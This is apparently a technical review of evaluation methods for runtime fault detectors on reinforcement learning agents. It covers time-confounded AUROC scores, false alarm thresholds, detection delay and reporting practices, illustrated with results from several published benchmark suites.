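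Testing at several severities avoids having to pick one. In the constant-scale test of Mittag and colleagues, PEDM's AUROC passes 0.8 at a scale of about 1.5. From that scale, an engineer can tell roughly how large a change has to be before PEDM separates it well from normal running. However, the sweep covers only one detector and one fault, so it can't show the severity at which the ranking of two detectors reverses. It would also have to be repeated for each kind of fault, since a larger fault isn't always easier to detect, as with stronger blur in Pong.

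The sweep does not list the lander's reward at each severity either. Missing a scale of 1.15 matters far more if the lander crashes than if it still lands safely. Before testing any detector, experimenters can run the frozen policy at each severity and record the reward lost after the onset. They can then plot AUROC against that loss. The range of severities should include faults that barely reduce the agent's reward, where an alarm may be unnecessary, and exclude those that end the episode within a few steps.

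## Scoring individual time steps

An AUROC compares the scores of abnormal steps with those of normal ones. When there are many test episodes, experimenters have to decide which steps to compare with each other, and that choice can change the result considerably.

### One AUROC per episode or one for all steps

Danesh and Fern compute an AUROC for each test episode and average the results. The alternative is to pool the steps of all episodes and compute a single AUROC. Suppose a detector gives these scores in two short episodes:

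| Episode | Normal steps | Abnormal steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 |
| B | 11, 12 | 13, 14 | 1 |
| Both pooled | 1, 2, 11, 12 | 3, 4, 13, 14 | 0.75 |

The average is 1, but the pooled figure is 0.75. The abnormal steps of episode A score lower than the normal steps of episode B, so no single threshold separates normal from abnormal in both episodes. A deployed monitor normally uses one threshold, so the pooled figure is closer to the performance its operator would see.

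Averaging also gives every episode the same weight. Under the onset rule of Nasvytis and colleagues, an episode can have as few as about five abnormal steps, and its very noisy AUROC would count as much as one based on a hundred. They write that random onsets give a balanced dataset in expectation, which suggests that they pool steps across episodes.

Some designs allow AUROC to be computed only on steps pooled across episodes. In their pick-and-place tests, Haider and colleagues label every step of 100 clean episodes as normal and every step of 100 altered episodes as abnormal. AUROC requires both kinds of step, and no single episode contains both.

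### Scores that rise with time

A mid-episode fault usually lasts until the episode ends, so a detector that outputs the step number as its score can have a perfect per-episode AUROC. A real detector whose score happens to rise over an episode also gets some of this boost to its AUROC.

Researchers who study time series outside reinforcement learning know this problem well. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) calls it run-to-failure bias. Many anomalies in a Yahoo dataset come near the end of a series, so a program could often succeed just by flagging the last point. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) proposes the broader name "nominal-to-anomaly bias" and suggests that the bias may be intrinsic to the task, since a system is more likely to work and then fail than the reverse. *PaAno* (2026) still lists anomalies that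 appear only at the end of a series among the flaws of common benchmarks.

The order of events is realistic, but comparing early and late steps does not reveal whether a late step scores high because of the fault or because it comes late in the episode. There is often no way to tell from a real machine's recorded data, but in a simulator, experimenters can run the same episode again without the fault.

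### The null baseline and the matched-time comparison

Mittag and colleagues use clean runs in two ways. Suppose a detector's score drifts upwards even in normal running, and experimenters test it on a weak and a strong fault, both starting at step 5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Weak fault | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
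| Strong fault | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The raw AUROC compares the scores from steps 5 to 8 of a faulty run with the scores from steps 1 to 4 of the same run. For both faults, every score in the later group is higher than every score in the earlier group, so the raw AUROC is 1.

The null baseline applies the same labels to the clean run, as though a fault had begun at step 5. The "abnormal" step scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.875. A detector with no time trend would get about 0.5.

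The adjusted score subtracts this trend from the raw score:

adjusted AUROC = min(1, max(0, raw AUROC − null AUROC + 0.5))

Here it is 1 − 0.875 + 0.5, or 0.625, for both faults.

The matched-time comparison discards the early steps and compares steps 5 to 8 of the faulty run with the same steps of the clean run. With the weak fault, the faulty step scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.625. With the strong fault, it scores higher in all 16, for an AUROC of 1.

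The strong fault shows why the adjusted score is a poor replacement for AUROC. A raw AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the adjusted score cannot exceed 1.5 minus the null AUROC, however obvious the fault is. The adjusted score can also be too high. If a detector's scores fall over time and its null AUROC is 0.38, a raw AUROC of 0.88 gives a perfect adjusted score. Mittag and colleagues treat the adjusted score as a diagnostic and base their rankings on the matched-time comparison.

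In that comparison, the weak fault has an AUROC of only 0.625, even though it raises the score at all four steps. This is because the program also compares different steps, such as step 5 of the faulty run with step 8 of the clean one, and the drift between those steps is larger than the effect of the fault. Experimenters could add a simpler measure, the share of steps at which the faulty run scores higher than the clean run at the same step. Here it would be 100 per cent.

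### What the correction did to two detectors

In OOD-RL-Bench, the correction mattered most for Lyapunov divergence, a detector that measures how quickly initially close trajectories spread apart. The raw and matched-time figures are averages over all nine injectors.

| Detector | Raw AUROC | Null AUROC | Matched-time AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.874 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.539 |

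Lyapunov divergence scores only 0.034 below PEDM on raw scores but 0.335 below it on matched-time scores, where it is barely better than guessing. Its raw score is strong, but nearly all of its apparent skill came from telling early steps from late ones. PEDM's score also fell, but PEDM kept most of its ability to separate faulty from clean running.

PEDM's null AUROC of 0.675 limited its adjusted score to at most 0.825, which is below the 0.874 it scored in the matched-time comparison.

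Kernel density estimation scores, by contrast, tend to fall during a clean LunarLander episode, so comparing early and late steps understates how well the method detects perturbations. A benchmark that doesn't correct for such drift can therefore rank a useless detector above a useful one.

### What matched-time scoring leaves in

With a post-hoc fault, the faulty and clean records come from the same flight, so any difference in score comes from the corrupted readings. An online fault makes the faulty flight diverge from the clean one after the onset, and Mittag and colleagues deliberately count these later consequences as part of what a detector may detect.

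A score can have a high matched-time AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose the clean lander stands on the pad for 200 of the 334 steps after the onset, while the faulty one never lands. A score that is 1 whenever the legs are off the ground and 0 otherwise would have a matched-time AUROC of 0.80, but it would raise a false alarm at the start of every normal flight, when the lander is still in the air.

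A separate AUROC for the first 20 or so steps after the onset, when the two flights are still similar, would help. A detector that scores well only later is probably responding to where the craft has gone.

If an episode ends early, for example because the pole falls ten steps after the onset, the program should compare those ten steps only with the same ten steps of the clean run. Including the rest of the clean run would again make the two groups of steps differ in time.

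### Precision and the share of abnormal steps

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common abnormal steps are, because it summarises precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share of abnormal steps, so a value no better than guessing in one suite can be a good result in another where abnormal steps are rarer.

In a LunarLander episode where the fault begins at step 166 of 500, the share of faulty steps is 0.668, so a detector that guesses would have an AUPRC of about 0.67 on the raw labels. The matched-time comparison has one clean step for every faulty one, which lowers the guessing level to 0.5. CUSUM's average matched-time AUPRC of 0.556 is slightly better than guessing, but its AUROC of 0.495 is not.

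The effect on precision is large. Take a threshold at which a detector flags 80 per cent of abnormal steps and 20 per cent of normal ones:

| Share of steps that are abnormal | 66.8% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct | 89% | 80% | 31% | 4% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every column. The last column applies to a machine that is faulty 1 per cent of the time, and an AUPRC from a balanced test would make the detector look far better than it would be on that machine. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* also lists unrealistically frequent anomalies as a flaw of popular datasets. Experimenters should report the AUPRC of random guessing beside every AUPRC, and can recompute precision for the fault rate they expect.

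### The false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection

AUROC and AUPRC both average over many thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. Many papers therefore also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of abnormal steps, often called FPR95. A perfect detector scores 0 and random guessing scores about 0.95, so a score of 0.5 is better than chance but still bad.

Two results from OOD-RL-Bench have almost the same AUROC but very different false alarm rates:

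| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False alarm rate at 95% detection (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.170 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density estimation | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.509 |

Kernel density estimation has to flag about half of the normal steps to catch 95 per cent of those with a stuck actuator. At 50 steps per second, that is roughly 25 false alarms a second. AUPRC does not reflect this, since it is higher for the stuck actuator than for dynamics scaling.

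This can happen when most abnormal steps are easy to detect and a few are indistinguishable from normal ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 abnormal steps score higher than all normal steps, while the other 10 have the same distribution of scores as normal steps. The AUROC is then 0.95. To detect 95 per cent of abnormal steps, the threshold must be low enough to flag half of those 10, which means it also flags half of the normal steps.

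For the stuck actuator, the invisible steps are probably those just after the onset, because kernel density estimation detects the unusual places the craft reaches, and reaching them takes time. With 334 abnormal steps, the 95 per cent rule allows at most 16 misses, or about a third of a second. The 0.509 therefore partly reflects the delay before detection, which may matter little to an operator who needs one timely alarm rather than one at every abnormal step. In the invented example, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of abnormal steps would cause no false alarms. A benchmark should also report the share of abnormal steps a detector catches when it flags only 1 per cent of normal ones.

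Haider and colleagues found a similar gap in their pick-and-place task when they replaced the box with a ball. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training state had an AUROC of 0.97, and PEDM had 0.98. But at 95 per cent detection, the distance detector flagged 23 per cent of normal steps and PEDM 8 per cent, so a difference of 0.01 near the top of the AUROC scale can accompany a nearly threefold difference in false alarms.

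AUROC and false alarm rate can rank detectors differently. On the fault that scales the lander's motion only when the main engine fires, PEDM had the highest AUROC, at 0.636, and a false alarm rate of 0.876. The detector based on window statistics had a lower false alarm rate, at 0.764, but its AUROC of 0.489 was no better than guessing.

These rates use a threshold derived from the abnormal scores, which nobody has before a fault occurs. An operator has to set the threshold from normal data instead, which can produce quite different alarms.

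### Older results that may share the time confound

No suite published before 2026 seems to report a null baseline. The risk varies by suite because it depends on when the perturbation starts, the length of the episodes and how the program combines them.

Danesh and Fern's results are the most exposed to this effect of time. The fault starts at a random time but lasts to the end of the episode, and they compute AUROC within each episode before averaging, so the faulty steps always come after the normal ones. A detector's lowest AUROC on any fault is a rough upper limit on how much time alone can contribute, unless a fault lowers the detector's scores. RIQN's average AUROC on the dynamics faults was between 0.78 and 0.87, depending on the environment, so the effect of time could be large.

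In the code released for the recurrent implicit quantile network detectors of Danesh and Fern (2021), a single setting fixes the perturbation's onset, and the example command for Acrobot sets it to step 20. That command may be only an illustration, but if the published scores used the same setting, they compare the first 20 steps, when the arm has barely begun to swing, with all later steps. The 10,000 nominal trajectories per environment would be enough to compute a null baseline without running the agent again.

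One scenario from Nasvytis and colleagues almost entirely avoids this problem because its observations are pure noise, so a detector cannot distinguish early time steps from late ones. DEXTER scored 0.89 there on first-order noise and 0.83 on second-order noise, which shows that it can detect correlated noise.

The CartPole results are harder to interpret because severe faults shorten the episodes. Suppose a fault is equally likely to start at any step and the program pools all steps. If the pole stays up after the fault, a detector that only counts steps has an AUROC of 0.83. If the pole always falls within a few steps, the same detector gets only about 0.67, since fewer abnormal steps come late. A detector whose score rises with time would therefore seem to get worse as faults become more severe. A rise in scores over time could have contributed to DEXTER's drop from 0.75 on minor faults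 to 0.62 on severe ones, along with its need for a full window of readings.

Aljaafari and colleagues label steps in the same way. For the correlated-noise tests, their tables repeat the scores of Nasvytis and colleagues for the older detectors, so any confound carries over. Their Pusher results look more suspicious. In seven of the ten tests (both sizes of action noise, action offset and outside force, and the minor change in body mass), PEDM scored 0.80, DEXTER scored 0.85, and DEEDEE scored 0.84 or 0.85. In the other three, PEDM's score rose to 0.84 on the severe change in body mass and fell to 0.50 on both action factors. If the detectors were responding to the faults, their scores should vary with the kind and size of fault. Responding mainly to the phase of the task could produce such repeated scores, because the arm reaches for the object early in an episode and has usually finished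 pushing it later. An error in the table is also possible. Scoring clean Pusher episodes with the same onsets would show whether time is the cause.

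## Scoring alarms, false alarms and delay

AUROC needs no threshold, but a monitoring program needs one to determine at every step whether to raise an alarm. A lower threshold detects faults sooner but causes more false alarms, so a detection delay is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

### Setting the threshold from normal data

An operator has to set the threshold without recordings of the fault, and the suites follow different rules.

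| Rule | Alarm threshold | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Clean percentile | A high percentile of the scores on normal steps | Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench |
| Clean maximum | The highest score on held-out normal steps | PEDM in OOD-RL-Bench |
| CUSUM peaks | A high percentile of the highest sums in normal episodes | DEXTER+C |
| Fixed value | A CUSUM threshold of 0.01 throughout | Danesh and Fern |

A threshold at the 99th percentile flags about 1 per cent of normal steps, however much held-out data there is. With a threshold at the maximum, the false-alarm rate depends on the amount of data. If new normal steps resemble the n held-out ones, each has a chance of about 1 in n + 1 of exceeding the maximum. Adding data can raise this threshold but never lower it, so one hard landing in the held-out data could delay PEDM's alarms in every later test.

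DEXTER+C controls the share of normal episodes that contain a false alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues calibrate it as follows:

1. Take held-out nominal episodes and split them into two halves.
2. Compute DEXTER's score at every step of the first half and average the scores to get Ā.
3. In each episode of the second half, start a sum at zero, add Aₜ − Ā at every step, and note the highest value the sum reaches.
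4. Set the threshold τ at the 99th percentile of these peaks, for a target of false alarms in 1 per cent of episodes.
5. In operation, run CUSUM with the same Ā and halt the agent when the sum exceeds τ.

Even with the missing reset in step 3 corrected, too few episodes can put the 1 per cent target out of reach. If the second half contains 20 episodes, a new normal episode has about a 1 in 21 (5 per cent) chance of exceeding even the highest peak. Conformal prediction corrects for this by choosing the peak in position (n + 1) × 0.99, rounded up, where n is the number of episodes and peaks are ranked from lowest to highest. This requires at least 99 episodes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a study of robot failure detection, uses a percentile without this correction and treats the resulting false alarm rate as approximate. DEXTER+C's false alarm rate is also best treated as approximate.

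The threshold also depends on episode length. Without slack, the peaks of DEXTER+C's sum grow roughly with the square root of the episode length, so a threshold calibrated on 200-step episodes would have to be about 2.2 times as high for 1,000-step episodes.

Experimenters can apply the same method to any detector without CUSUM by taking the highest score in each clean episode. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its thresholds at the 90th percentile of these maxima. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls such a constant threshold simple but conservative. It is especially conservative when a detector's scores rise during a normal episode, as PEDM's do in LunarLander, because the late peaks make the threshold needlessly high for the early steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead varies the threshold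 by time step, following the average score in normal episodes. This requires episodes with matching time steps, as ACTI-Forward's correction does.

### False alarms per step and per episode

OOD-RL-Bench has 166 normal steps before each fault begins. If a detector flags 1 per cent of normal steps and the flags are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm before the fault is

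1 − 0.99¹⁶⁶ ≈ 0.81

or 81 per cent. To bring this down to 1 per cent of episodes, the detector could flag only about one normal step in 16,500.

In practice, flags are not independent, because neighbouring steps have similar scores. If 1 per cent of steps are flagged, an average of 1.66 steps in 166 are flagged, but the share of episodes with at least one flag depends on how the flags cluster.

| How the flagged steps fall | Episodes with a false alarm |
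|---|---|
| Independently | 81% |
| In runs of 10, at random times | About 15% |
| In runs of 50, at random times | About 3% |
| On every step of one episode in 100 | 1% |
| At least once in every episode | 100% |

Clustering usually lowers the share of affected episodes, but the last row shows that dependence can also raise it. A detector that always reacts to the push the lander receives at the start of its flight would raise a false alarm in every episode. Experimenters can't convert one rate into the other without knowing the pattern, so they have to count the clean episodes that contain an alarm.

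A threshold based on episode maxima remains valid when steps within an episode are correlated, because each episode contributes only one number and simulated episodes with different seeds are independent. Successive runs of a real robot may not be independent, since they share the same worn joints and lighting. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates on trajectory maxima, warns that wear, sensor drift and changing conditions can make the real false alarm rate differ from the guaranteed rate. A robot subject to these changes may need regular recalibration.

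Papers that report a false-alarm rate per episode need to state the episode's length. A LunarLander episode of 500 steps lasts 10 seconds, so a false alarm in 1 per cent of episodes means about one every 17 minutes of flight.

### Short delays with many false alarms

Danesh and Fern's detectors took between 2.6 and 10.5 steps on average to raise an alarm, with each average taken over the four sensor faults or the four dynamics faults in one environment. But they raised false alarms on 7 to 20 per cent of normal time steps. Even at 7 per cent, 100 normal steps would almost certainly include a false alarm if the flags were independent. Danesh and Fern consider these rates too high for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude.

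At such rates, a detector can have a short delay by luck. Suppose a program ignores the data and raises an alarm at each step with probability p, independently of all other steps. Its expected delay is

(1 − p) / p

A detector that raises alarms at random with probability p per step has an average delay of (1 − p)/p steps. For p = 0.17, this is 4.9 steps, or 5.9 if the onset step counts as a delay of one. On CartPole's sensor faults, RIQN had a false alarm rate of 0.17 per normal step and an average delay of 5.06 steps, so it detected the faults about as quickly as random alarms would.

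The table compares RIQN with random alarms at the same per-step rate in every environment. Delays are in steps.

| Environment | Sensor faults: false alarm rate | RIQN delay | Random delay | Dynamics faults: false alarm rate | RIQN delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.09 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| CartPole | 0.17 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| LunarLander | 0.07 | 5.1 | 13.3 | 0.08 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
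| Ant | 0.11 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 13.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| Hopper | 0.12 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Walker2D | 0.12 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 0.11 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

RIQN was faster than random alarms in most rows. The 7.34-step delay for HalfCheetah with sensor faults is probably a misprint for 4.34, because only 4.34 fits the average that Danesh and Fern report for their four detectors.

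The other three detectors did worse in CartPole. A version of RIQN that averages its samples, a network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest took 6.5 to 8.9 steps to detect a fault and raised false alarms on 16 to 20 per cent of normal steps. All three were slower than random alarms on both groups of faults. Yet their AUROCs there ranged from 0.77 to 0.95, so they are unlikely to be truly worse than chance.

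A likelier explanation is that the independence assumption fails. A CUSUM can stay above its threshold for many steps, so its false alarms may come in runs with long gaps between them. If runs last L steps on average and start at random, the expected delay becomes

L (1 − p)² / p

If false alarms come in runs of ten steps and fill 17% of steps (p = 0.17), the average delay expected by chance is about 40 steps, which every detector in Danesh and Fern's tests would easily beat. The published averages do not show how the false alarms cluster, so they cannot settle whether this is the right comparison.

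Experimenters can measure a null delay by picking a random step in each clean episode, pretending that a fault began there, and counting the steps until the next alarm. This method preserves any clustering in the false alarms and doesn't assume that they are independent.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a standard correction for chance, which subtracts the score expected at random and divides by the largest possible improvement over it. Applied to delay, it gives

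corrected score = 1 − measured delay / null delay

where 1 is an immediate alarm and 0 is no better than chance. Using the independent random delays in place of measured null delays, RIQN gets 0.81 on Ant's dynamics faults and −0.04 on CartPole's sensor faults.

### Long delays with unequal thresholds

Delays are far longer in OOD-RL-Bench, where a fault lasts 334 steps. The table gives each detector's average delay over all nine injectors, and its averages for the injectors it detects fastest and slowest.

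| Detector | Average delay (steps) | Quickest injector | Slowest injector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window statistics | 49 | 0 | 225 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 109 | 0 | 267 |
| Autoencoder | 130 | 0 | 282 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 132 | 0 | 294 |
| CUSUM | 146 | 6 | 314 |
| Kernel density estimation | 163 | 0 | 304 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 262 | 154 | 334 |
| PEDM | 272 | 115 | 334 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest average delay. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to its threshold, which is the maximum clean score. Most of the others use a percentile of clean scores, which more normal steps exceed. The table therefore compares threshold rules as much as detectors. With a percentile threshold, PEDM would raise alarms sooner but would also raise more false alarms.

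Some of the fastest alarms may be due to chance. On delayed observations, the detector based on window statistics raised alarms fastest, after 72.6 steps on average, but its AUROC was only 0.533. Independent random alarms on about 1.3 per cent of steps would have the same average detection delay, and a threshold near the 99th percentile of clean scores would produce alarms at roughly that rate. When the lander's motion was scaled only while its main engine fired, CUSUM was the fastest at 145.9 steps, with an AUROC of 0.470. Random alarms on about 0.6 per cent of steps would have the same detection delay.

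The published results files include the clean-run alarm rates needed to check this, but the paper's tables omit them. Adding them to the tables beside the delays would show which detectors are fast because they respond to the fault.

### Missed faults and early alarms

Mittag and colleagues count a missed fault as a delay of 334 steps. This penalises misses, but the average delay then combines late detections with missed faults. PEDM's average delay on the sudden scaling of the lander's motion was 297.3 steps over 20 episodes. It could have caught every fault after an average of about 297 steps, or missed 17 of the 20 and caught the other three after an average of about 89.

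The value assigned to a miss can also reverse a ranking. Suppose detector A catches 80 per cent of faults after 10 steps and misses the rest, while detector B catches all of them after 60 steps. A has the shorter mean delay if misses are excluded, but B does if each miss counts as a delay of more than 260 steps.

| How a miss counts | A's average delay | B's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10 | 60 |
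| As 200 steps | 48 | 60 |
| As 334 steps | 75 | 60 |

Nasvytis and colleagues count a miss as a delay equal to the maximum episode length, which can exceed any possible delay. If a fault begins at step 150 of a 200-step episode, an alarm at the last step has a delay of about 50, while a miss counts as 200.

Leaving misses out is worse, because a detector could then improve its average by missing every fault that is hard to detect. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) gave examples in which a detector misses an anomaly or raises another false alarm, but its average alert delay, which counts only detected anomalies, stays the same. They checked 37 metrics against nine properties that a good metric should have, such as giving better scores for earlier alarms and fewer false ones, and none had all nine.

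Detection delay does not count alarms raised before the onset. In OOD-RL-Bench, the delay runs from the onset at step 166 to the first alarm at or after that step, so a program that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero. A detector that raises alarms at steps 100 and 170 has a delay of four steps, even though a real operator would have stopped the lander at step 100, before anything was wrong.

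Experimenters should therefore sort the perturbed episodes into three groups: those with an alarm before the onset, those whose first alarm comes after it, and those with no alarm. They should compute the delay only from the second group and report the shares of the other two beside it. This also matches how DEXTER+C works, since it halts the agent at the first alarm and the agent would never reach the fault after an early alarm.

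### One lucky alarm in a long fault

In time-series anomaly detection outside reinforcement learning, giving too much credit for a single alarm can inflate scores. Under point adjustment, long a standard scoring rule in that field, flagging any one step of an anomaly counts as flagging all of it. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to make a human operator investigate. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

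It also rewards random alarms. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced Kim and colleagues' finding that random scores can get a near-perfect F1 this way, with an F1 of 0.89 on synthetic data.

Point adjustment would especially inflate scores on perturbation-injection benchmarks, because their faults last so long. If a detector raised independent random alarms on 1 per cent of steps in OOD-RL-Bench, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one fell within the 334 abnormal steps. Its ordinary F1, computed from the expected counts, would be about 0.02, and point adjustment would raise it to 0.98. OOD-RL-Bench does not adjust its step-level F1, but its segment recall may be inflated in the same way if any overlap with the fault counts as a detection.

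Scoring every step separately avoids this problem but rewards coverage too much. *DQE* (2026) criticises metrics that rank a detector that flags most of one long anomaly above one that briefly flags every anomaly. In OOD-RL-Bench, where each episode has 334 abnormal steps, a detector that flags all of them in half of the episodes and none in the others finds 50 per cent of abnormal steps. One that flags only the first 30 steps of every fault finds 9 per cent, even though it warns the operator of every fault immediately.

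Setting a deadline for detection is a better compromise. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a variant of point adjustment that counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k steps, and *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) uses k = 5. Random alarms on 1 per cent of steps would meet that deadline for only 5 per cent of anomalies. At the 17 per cent rate from CartPole, they would meet it for 61 per cent, so a deadline does not remove the need to limit false alarms.

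In reinforcement learning, the deadline for an alarm can be based on how long the agent takes to fail after a fault. In the earlier CartPole example, the pole reached the failure limit 20 steps after the angle sensor froze, so an alarm at step 25 would be useless. A slow drift in a lander might allow hundreds of steps to respond. Experimenters can run the trained policy, with its weights fixed, under each fault to measure the time to failure, then set the deadline early enough for a safe controller to take over.

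### What to report

Every detector should have the same false alarm limit, stated as the share of clean episodes of a given length in which it may raise an alarm. For a limit of 5 per cent, experimenters would take the highest score, or the highest CUSUM value, in each held-out clean episode and set the threshold from those peaks. A 5 per cent limit needs at least 19 of these episodes, and considerably more for a stable threshold. Experimenters should then measure the actual false alarm rate on separate clean episodes.

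At that threshold, the main results should be the share of episodes with an alarm before onset, the share of faults missed, and the delay. The median delay is more useful than the average here because it does not depend on the delay assigned to a miss, as long as that delay is longer than any detection delay and the detector catches more than half of the faults.

One budget may still favour one detector, so a benchmark should also show the full trade-off. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* varies its false alarm budget from 1 to 100 per cent of episodes in steps of one percentage point and plots accuracy against detection time. For an injected fault, a simpler curve would show the share caught by the deadline at each budget. Two invented detectors might compare like this:

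| Clean episodes with a false alarm | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detector A catches by the deadline | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Faults detector B catches by the deadline | 50% | 60% | 65% |

B is better for a machine that is expensive to stop, and A is better for one where a missed fault is worse than an interruption. Wagner and colleagues propose a single score, ALARM, with a setting for how many false alarms one detected anomaly can offset. The default is two. A single score makes ranking easier, but the right setting differs between machines, and a curve lets readers choose their own trade-off.

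Papers should also report every run. Lyu tested what happens when someone runs random detectors repeatedly and reports only the best result. A single run of random scores came within 10 per cent of the best real detector's AUROC on 4 per cent of 250 time series, and the best of 11 runs did so on about a quarter. Reporting only the best run also makes delays look shorter. With 20 test episodes and alarms on 17 per cent of steps, the best of five random detectors would have an average delay of about 3.5 steps, against 4.9 for a typical one.

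## Comparing detector families on the published suites

Seven papers from 2021 to 2026 compare detectors on numerical readings. PEDM, an ensemble that predicts the next state from the current state and action, appears in five of them and is the main link between the suites. Only the two 2026 papers use matched-time scores, so elapsed time may account for part of any AUROC in the earlier papers.

### Sensor faults and dynamics faults

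Danesh and Fern compared RIQN, their recurrent forecaster, with a version that averages its samples, a network that makes a single prediction, and a random forest. Across environments, the four detectors' mean AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 on sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 on dynamics faults.

The table gives each detector's average over six of the seven environments, with one-step forecasts.

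| Detector | Sensor faults | Dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|
| RIQN | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| RIQN, averaged samples | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Single-prediction network | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.77 |

This comparison leaves out Walker2D, whose sensor-fault scores look wrong. In the other six environments, RIQN scored at least 0.98 on sensor faults and the random forest at most 0.84. In Walker2D, RIQN scored 0.74 and the random forest 0.996. Reversing the order of the four values in that row would restore the usual ranking, so the columns may have been switched.

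The sensor averages also seem to leave out drift. RIQN's sensor average is 1.000 in Acrobot, LunarLander and Ant, which is possible only if it scored 1.000 on every fault included. Yet Danesh and Fern write that one-step forecasts did much worse on drift than on the other three sensor faults. In Acrobot, RIQN averages 0.890 over all eight faults and 0.834 over the four dynamics faults, so its average over all four sensor faults must be 0.946. If it scored 1.000 on the three besides drift, it scored about 0.78 on drift. The same calculation gives drift scores between 0.61 and 0.79 across all six environments. With drift included, RIQN's sensor average would be 0.90 to 0.95, still well above its dynamics average.

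Using five models instead of one raised RIQN's average AUROC by 0.028 to 0.075, depending on the environment. Removing RIQN's memory cells lowered the average from 0.890 to 0.783 in Acrobot and from 0.865 to 0.798 in Ant, even though the version without memory received a window of past observations instead. Both results are averages over all the faults, so they don't show which faults memory helps with.

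### Best trials and average trials

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro put the best of five trials in their main tables for CartPole and Pendulum, as they did for Pong. For detectors that vary a lot between trials, the best trial is far above the mean. These are some of their CartPole results:

| Change | Detector | Best AUROC | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity × 8 | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.112 |
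| Gravity × 10 | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.045 |
| Push ÷ 10 | DropConnect | 0.921 | 0.791 | 0.127 |
| Push ÷ 4 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.049 |
| Cart mass × 3 | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.013 |

If trial results follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best of five therefore adds about 0.13 to the result of a detector with a standard deviation of 0.112, but only about 0.05 for one with a standard deviation of 0.045, which favors the less reliable detector.

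In Pendulum, this changes the comparison. Two detectors faced the same three changes there, each of which multiplied a parameter by five:

| Change | Monte Carlo dropout, best (mean) | DropConnect, best (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.727 (0.661) | 0.602 (0.586) |
| Length | 0.656 (0.614) | 0.726 (0.636) |
| Mass | 0.726 (0.684) | 0.715 (0.596) |

On mass, dropout and DropConnect appear tied when judged by their best trials, but dropout's mean is 0.088 higher. Three of DropConnect's five trials scored below 0.55, which is close to guessing. On length, DropConnect's lead shrinks from 0.070 to 0.022.

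The ensemble's only Pendulum scores are for two other changes, a much shorter rod (mean 0.602) and a much lighter one (mean 0.573). Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro write that the ensemble's scores varied least between trials in every environment. That is doubtful for CartPole, where the ensemble's standard deviations were 0.045 and 0.064, while dropout's ranged from 0.013 to 0.069.

The paper also reports higher scores for agents that choose among a few actions by Q-value than for the Pendulum agent, which outputs a continuous action. The tasks differ too, so it is unclear whether the learning algorithm causes the gap, and the paper calls for more experiments.

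### PEDM against RIQN

Haider and colleagues reported that PEDM detected perturbations better than existing methods from related fields. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM beat RIQN and the other baselines in almost all of the new scenarios with altered dynamics, where RIQN did much worse. On the older environments of Danesh and Fern, PEDM and RIQN tied for first.

The new scenarios may suit PEDM better because several of them alter the agent's actions, which RIQN does not use. Half of the older faults act on sensors, and RIQN already scored nearly perfectly on those.

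### Noise that becomes correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues predicted that PEDM would miss changes in noise that affect only its correlation over time, and their tests mostly confirmed this. They compared PEDM with DEXTER, which computes statistics on a ten-step window, and with two statistical changepoint detectors, which look for a shift in the average of a data stream. Aljaafari and colleagues later ran DEEDEE, the two-statistic version of DEXTER, on the same scenarios.

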